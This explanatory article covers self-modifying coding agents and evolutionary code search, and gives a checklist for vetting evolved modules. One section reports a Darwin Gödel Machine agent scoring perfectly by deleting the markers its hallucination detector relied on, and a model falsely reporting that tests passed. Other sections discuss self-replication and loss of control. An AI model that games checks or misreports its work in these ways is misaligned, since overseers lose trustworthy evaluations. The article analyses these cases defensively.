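A longer search, with 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. SWE-bench Lite is a better test because it has 207 tasks that the search had not used. The evolved agent solved 40.1% of these and the starting agent 34.8%, a difference of 11 tasks. SWE-agent, a leading human design, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the evolved agent, so the improvement over the starting agent is more convincing than the lead over the human design.

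Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of how good an agent's descendants will become would be enough to imitate the Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent's score matters and that proofs use no resources. Their system only estimates this from the descendants that already exist, so the theorem doesn't show that its choices are the best possible.

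### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce fabricated tool calls. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without calling any tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect invented tool use, the scaffold put markers in the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding invented tool use and up to 1 more for using real tools in every call to the model.

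In a run of 150 iterations, agent 96 scored an average of 1.67 by honest means. Its lineage had improved the records of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting a supposed tool result if no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. In outline, this was the important change:

```python
# before
log.append({TOOL_MARKER: tool_name})

# after
log.append({"tool_invocation": {"name": tool_name}})
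```

The new version recorded the same information without the markers. The model then had no markers to copy, so the check found nothing, even though the model was still inventing tool use. The agents had been instructed not to change the markers.

The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. They report that exploits were more frequent when the functions were visible, but they give no rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Hiding them didn't stop agent 114, because the check depended on markers that the agent's own code wrote. It would be safer to record tool calls in the environment that runs the tools, where edits to the agent can't change the record.

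The archive stores the code changes that led to each agent, so the researchers could spot the exploit by reading the two changes behind agent 114 and seeing that the markers were gone. But the record helps only if someone reads it. A comment in the new code mentions only a "structured format", so a reader could mistake the change for routine tidying. A perfect score after two modifications is a better reason to inspect the code.

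The other safeguards mostly protected the computer. The agents ran in isolation with time limits and limited network access, they could modify only their own Python code, and nobody used them for real software development. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour. None of these limits would prevent an agent from exploiting its score, since agent 114 did so while staying within all of them.

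The main experiments had another possible leak. When o1 diagnosed a failure, it had access to the benchmark's private tests and their results, and could have passed answers to the agent. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this. The SWE-bench winner also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, and stored SWE-bench answers could not explain that gain.

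### Why faults persist

In an ordinary search, a child can inherit a fault because it copies its parent's code. A self-modifying agent can also pass on faults through the tools it uses to write the child. Suppose an agent's editing tool sometimes drops the last line of a file. The child inherits the tool, and the tool may also have damaged other parts of the child's code. A later agent that repairs the tool has to use the faulty tool to do it, and the repair doesn't restore the lines already lost.

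The version without an archive always continued from the latest agent that could still edit code, so one bad modification made the next improvement harder. After 80 iterations, it had gained only 3 points on SWE-bench. An archive lets the search return to an ancestor from before the bad modification.

This works for faults that lower the score. Nothing selects against a fault that doesn't affect the score, and a fault that raises it is likely to spread. Clade scores don't solve this, because descendants that inherit an exploit also get inflated scores. Faults caused by a corrupted benchmark can also remain in the agents after someone corrects the benchmark.

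*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of undoing changes to Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which reverses self-modifications that have not led to faster long-term gains. Undoing changes still depends on measuring success correctly, so when people discover an exploit, they should suspect every descendant of the agent that introduced it, including those whose code no longer contains it. The safest course is to restart from the last ancestor without the exploit and score its new descendants with the corrected evaluator.

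### Breeding and open evolution

Some biologists worry about what happens if people lose control of selection. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made this argument in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in PNAS in April 2026. The abstract, as posted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection comes from an open environment, and the variants that persist and copy themselves most successfully become common, whether or not anyone wants them.

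The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where part of the team works, warns that developers breeding AI systems will probably select for cognitive ability, which may weaken their control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that developers can judge complex systems only by testing their behaviour, which can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

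In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry replies that present systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop further. A deployed language model gains no descendants by deceiving anyone. Boudry thinks natural selection could give systems a drive for self-preservation, but only after millions of rounds. Judging by behaviour isn't new, since people bred dogs for millennia without understanding genetics.

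The Darwin Gödel Machine fits Boudry's description in most respects, because its agents can't start copies of themselves and the search ends when the researchers stop it. But an agent that exploits its score can gain more descendants, so the argument about deployed models doesn't fully apply here. Agent 114 shows that breeders may not get the trait they wanted. That is a risk of poor selection by people, not evidence that AI systems are already evolving on their own.

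Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list five properties that could show when a system is getting closer to open evolution. The Darwin Gödel Machine has some of them:

| Property | In the Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| Creates new instances on its own | No, an outer program starts every agent |
| Passes on changes | Yes, through the agent's code |
| Produces variation | Yes, agents rewrite their own code |
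| Faces selection | Yes, by a benchmark that people chose |
| Can act on outside systems | Very little, because it runs in isolation |

If an agent could rent its own servers and start copies of itself there, the first and last rows would change, and its survival would no longer depend only on the benchmark. Rana and Singh therefore want rules against agents acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision. Boudry doubts that the danger is close but also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

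## Deciding whether an evolved module may be used

Most evolved modules can't rewrite themselves, so people have time to inspect the winning module before relying on it. The procedure below starts with automatic checks, which can rule out a bad module before anyone spends hours reading it.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rescore with a stricter evaluator | Known exploits, lucky scores, overfitting | Gaps that both evaluators share |
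| 2. Remove parts and rescore | Code that adds nothing, gains that come only from tuned constants | Harm that doesn't affect the score |
| 3. Read the lineage | Deleted checks, branches for particular test settings | Faults that appear only when the code runs |
| 4. Review security and dependencies | Unsafe operations, unsuitable libraries | Flaws that nobody knows about yet |
| 5. Test within the surrounding system | Speedups that disappear, damage to other modules | Conditions that the test system doesn't reproduce |
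| 6. Release to a small share of traffic | Real inputs that nobody thought to test | Rare faults and slow damage |
| 7. Keep a way back | Nothing, but it limits the damage from missed faults | Damage that has already happened |

### Rescoring the winner

The stricter evaluator should combine the held-out cases with every check the team has thought of since the search began. It should also score the starting program, because the winner has to beat the program it would replace.

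This second test often changes the result. EvoTrace, the collection of 121 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues published in May 2026, includes ten programming-contest problems on which the search saw only public scores. For 30 combinations of system and problem, they compared the starting program and the winner on the contest's private tests:

| System | Problems | Private rating rose | Fell | Unchanged |
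|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The private rating fell as often as it rose. Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by these counts three did. Some changes were large. On one problem, OpenEvolve's winner gained 1,606 rating points and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. The counts are too small to rank the systems, and the problem predicted overfitting better than the system did.

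### Finding the source of the gain

The next step is to undo the winner's edits one at a time, rescoring after each removal. If the score doesn't change, the edit can stay out, which leaves less code to review. It is best to rescore each time because two edits may do the same job, so removing either one leaves the score unchanged but removing both loses the gain.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* shows how useful it is to separate the edits. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, and TPUs are Google's AI chips. AlphaEvolve made one central operation 2.5 times as fast, and the researchers traced most of the gain to three changes. Handling eight steps of a loop together cut the time from 10 to 7.8 milliseconds, loading data in smaller blocks cut it to 6.3, and removing a number conversion cut it to about 3.5. (The 2.5-fold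 figure covers the whole operation, which now takes 4 milliseconds.)

An evolved program's gain sometimes comes from better constants. Pelleriti and colleagues tested this with EvoReplay, their tool for rerunning parts of a stored search. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs, had a language model choose up to eight adjustable numbers in each, and used 24 evaluations to try other values. This improved 22 programs, left 8 unchanged and made 6 worse. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final winner of the same run, and 13 matched or beat it. On mathematical problems, tuning an earlier program can therefore often replace the later part of a search. This doesn't show that evolution contributed nothing, because evolution had produced the programs that were tuned.

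Before accepting a winner, a team should tune the constants of its starting program on the same cases. If the tuned program does as well, the team can install that instead and review only a few changed numbers.

Badly chosen constants can also hide a good change. In one example from *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), which describes automated work on a search-ranking model, a new design improved the main measure by only 0.068%. Correcting the learning rate, which had been inherited from the old design, raised the improvement to 0.159%. A team with slower experiments might have discarded the design.

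### Reading the lineage

Reading all 10,672 programs in EvoTrace would take about 1,780 hours at ten minutes each. Reading only the edits that led to each run's winning program would take about 100 hours, because there are only about 600 of them across all 121 runs. The median winner took six edits on mathematics tasks and four on programming tasks.

The nine types of edit in EvoTrace suggest what a reviewer should ask:

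| Type of edit | What changes | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Only numbers or settings | Do the new values suit only the measured cases? |
| Local refinement | A detail of an existing routine | Does it still handle unusual inputs? |
| Architectural change | The core method | When is the new method worse? |
| Composition | A new part joins the existing code | Does the module need it? |
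| Efficiency | The same work at lower cost | Is the output the same for every input? |
| Bug fix | A fault | Does other code rely on the old behaviour? |
| External dependency | A library comes or goes | Who maintains it? |
| Pruning | A feature or branch disappears | Did it protect against anything? |
| Refactor | The arrangement of the code | Does the edit also change behaviour? |

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds ratios for raising it were 3.58 for external dependencies, 1.61 for efficiency and 1.55 for architectural changes. If other edits succeed 20% of the time, an odds ratio of 3.58 means a success rate of about 47%. The figure for dependencies is uncertain because it is based on 104 edits, and the language model that labelled them did poorly on this type in a human check. Efficiency edits made up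 a larger share of the winners' lineages than of the search as a whole (1.42 times), as did tuning (1.27) and composition (1.21).

A reviewer can save time by comparing the winning program with the starting program before reading the individual edits, because this comparison leaves out lines that the search deleted and later restored. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines had been deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The lines usually came back after about five iterations. In one run, the search changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the original value, and then removed and restored it again. According to the paper's appendix, the 30% also includes lines that differ from the deleted ones only in their numbers, comments or spacing, so the share of exact copies is probably lower.

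The most useful check is to find the condition under which an edit is correct. The number conversion in the encryption code was unnecessary because the values ran only from 0 to 255. The format it used stores whole numbers exactly up to 256 but turns 257 into 256, so the edit would be wrong for a caller with larger values.

Enterprise code has similar traps. Borra, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Salesforce's *CodeEvolve*, which is separate from the system of the same name by Assumpção and colleagues, to speed up seven Java functions. In one of them, the search replaced `replaceAll()` with the faster `replace()`. These treat special characters differently:

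```java
"a.b".replaceAll(".", "-")   // "---", because "." matches any character
"a.b".replace(".", "-")      // "a-b"
```

The edit is safe if the search text never contains such characters, which a reader can check in a minute.

An earlier program in the lineage may also be a better choice than the winner. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), AlphaEvolve evolved probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. An early program made a fairly simple change, while one from the end of the run had complicated gating and regularisation. If two such programs do equally well on held-out cases, the simpler one is preferable because it is easier to maintain.

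Teams should store the exact program, because they can't count on getting it again from the same prompt. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a run had found a new best program and sent each stored prompt to a language model ten times. Nearly all the regenerated programs ran, but almost none matched the original, and the median score was 76% of the original's. They conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible, but this percentage compares total scores and doesn't show how much of the gain was recovered. For example, if the parent program scored 0.80 and the original new best program scored 1.00, a copy of the parent would already reach 80%.

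### From the code to live use

The security review covers new libraries, access to files and networks, and any deleted safety checks, since deleting a check can raise the score. For each new library, someone should check its licence and known flaws and pin its version. This matters even for small programs, as one edit in EvoTrace added two numerical libraries to a mathematics program.

The module then has to run with the software around it. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel for training Gemini by 23% but reduced training time by 1%. The encryption researchers first evolved polynomial multiplication alone and got no speedup in the complete operation. They made progress after they let the search change more of the code and scored each version on the complete operation.

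Other modules may also depend on behaviour that no test covers. Two of the Salesforce functions calculate hash values, which Java uses to organise stored items. A new calculation can change the order in which a collection lists its contents, and code that relies on the old order may fail.

Releasing the module to a small share of traffic exposes it to real inputs. The test should compare similar requests handled at the same time, with the module as the only difference. This isn't always possible. The live test in *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* bundled many changes, so it couldn't show the effect of any one of them. The paper also warns that bugs can improve a metric, so the code needs an audit even after a good result.

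To be able to return to the old program, someone should keep a copy of it and test the switch back before the release. The old program must also be able to read any data that the new one writes.

### How documented uses were checked

Published uses differ greatly in how much they reveal about these steps:

| Use | Checks described | Evidence of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Google's data-centre scheduling | Simulation, then recent workloads the search had not seen | Google's measurements after release: 0.7% of computing capacity recovered |
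| Encryption code for TPUs | Random and hidden tests, security parameters, human review | Speed on the real chips, but no effect in production |
| Salesforce's Java functions | Compilation, unit tests, code analysis, review by a language model | Speed on replayed production traffic in an isolated system |
| Google's Spanner database | None | Company statement: 20% less extra writing to storage |
| Kinaxis's forecasting | Early tests on benchmark data | Company statement: over 22% better on key accuracy measures |

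The scheduling heuristic has the best evidence. According to Novikov and colleagues, it had been in production for over a year by May 2025. It gives each machine a score for a new job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 free processors and 16 gigabytes scores −3, and one with 4 free processors and 80 gigabytes scores −5.8. The job goes to the first machine, which leaves the second machine's processors free for jobs that need its memory.

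A reader can understand this formula in minutes and ask, for example, what happens when a job requests no memory and m is 0. The possible harm is limited because the scheduler scores only machines that can run the job. A bad score can waste capacity, but it can't put a job on a machine without room for it. But the 0.7% is Google's own figure, and the researchers don't explain how they separated the heuristic's effect from other changes.

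The encryption team encrypted random inputs, ran the evolved code and checked the decrypted results. For a second encryption scheme, they used hidden tests with known outputs. They also required at least 128-bit security whenever the search could change the security parameters. Early tests had missed some values of a small lookup table, so the team extended the evaluator to check every value. A programmer still reviews the best program before merging it, because automatically proving it equivalent to the original remains unsolved.

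Salesforce reports an average speedup of 15.22 times, but most of that comes from one function:

| Function | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Filtering a collection | 90.34 |
| Generating variants of an identifier | 8.44 |
| Hashing a domain pair | 2.06 |
| Constructing a name | 1.85 |
| Comparing names | 1.39 |
| Hashing a field identifier | 1.27 |
| Preparing records for import | 1.21 |

The median is 1.85, and without the first function the average is 2.7. That function originally searched a whole list for every item, and the new version uses a hash set. Borra and colleagues don't report how much of the application's time these functions take or what happened after any deployment, so the effect on Salesforce's customers is unknown. They also acknowledge that code analysis and review by a language model can't fully establish that two programs behave the same way.

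Company statements need more caution. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that the advertising company WPP had gained 10% in accuracy. WPP itself, quoted by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, reported a gain of 5 to 10% depending on the use, and neither source describes the test.

### What researchers did by hand

The 11 mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* did little of the coding but still had a lot to do. Many began with a brief description, let an assistant write the set-up and then corrected it. They also changed the scores when a search got stuck. One wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible, but the score didn't show whether an attempt was close. The mathematician and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit with a high penalty for each missed edge. The mathematician warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem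 from cutting them all.

The mathematicians checked new runs several times on the first day, then about once a day or less. When a result looked promising, they tested whether it was real, looked for the idea behind it, and sometimes let the search continue in case a simpler solution appeared.

Participants had trouble telling their experiments apart, and when they asked the assistant to change one function, it sometimes damaged the rest of the evaluation code. Before accepting a module, a team should therefore confirm which version of the evaluator produced its score.

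The study comes from AlphaEvolve's own developers. Its participants had no strict limits on computing costs, so teams on a tight budget may work differently.

Like the mathematicians, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* started with a small run. It then investigated why held-out results were worse than the optimised scores before running a larger search.

Better tools may reduce this work. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes a tool that one expert used to guide a search for seven days without writing code. The expert gradually moved from steering to monitoring and reported less tedious code review. This is one person's experience of running a search, so it doesn't show that the winning module can be used without anyone reading its code.

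### A worked decision

Suppose a mail-order company evolves a module that chooses a box for each order and arranges the items in it. Before the search begins, the team decides that a new module must cut the average cost on held-out orders by at least 3%, obey every handling rule and return a result within 200 milliseconds.

The winner has five edits in its lineage. The team scores every program in it on the search's 400 orders and on 1,000 held-out ones:

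| Program | Search cost | Held-out cost | Latest edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | €6.00 | €6.10 | None |
| After edit 1 | €5.88 | €5.98 | Changes three constants |
| After edit 2 | €5.62 | €5.74 | Places the longest items first |
| After edit 3 | €5.50 | €5.66 | Tries more orientations for each item |
| After edit 4 | €5.47 | €5.66 | Adds a geometry library |
| After edit 5 (winner) | €5.40 | €5.67 | Removes an orientation check |

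The winner saves 10% on the orders used in the search and 7% on the held-out orders, so it meets the cost target. Tuning the starting program's constants brings its held-out cost down to €5.96, which accounts for about a third of the winner's gain. The last two edits save nothing on held-out orders, and the library introduced in edit 4 hasn't been updated for three years.

The team finds a more serious problem when it reads edit 5, which deleted the check that kept bottles upright. The evaluator tested only size and weight, so the team adds a test for upright bottles. Six of the held-out orders contain bottles, and the winner lays them on their side in four of the six, so the team rejects it.

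The program after edit 3 still has the check and doesn't need the library. But the team noticed it because of its held-out result, so they test it on 1,000 new orders and another 200 that contain bottles. The average cost on the new orders falls from €6.08 to €5.67, or 6.7%, with a 95% interval from 5.6% to 7.9%. Every bottle stays upright. When it runs inside the packing software, the program takes more than 200 milliseconds only for orders of more than 60 items, so the team sends those orders to the old module.

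The team accepts this program for 5% of orders for two weeks. The old module stays installed, and they have tested switching back to it. They will switch back if the saving falls below 3%, a box breaks a handling rule, or damage claims rise. At 8,000 orders a day, the trial covers 5,600 orders. A fault that affects one order in 10,000 would have a 57% chance of not appearing during the trial, so the software will continue to check the handling rules for every box after the trial ends.
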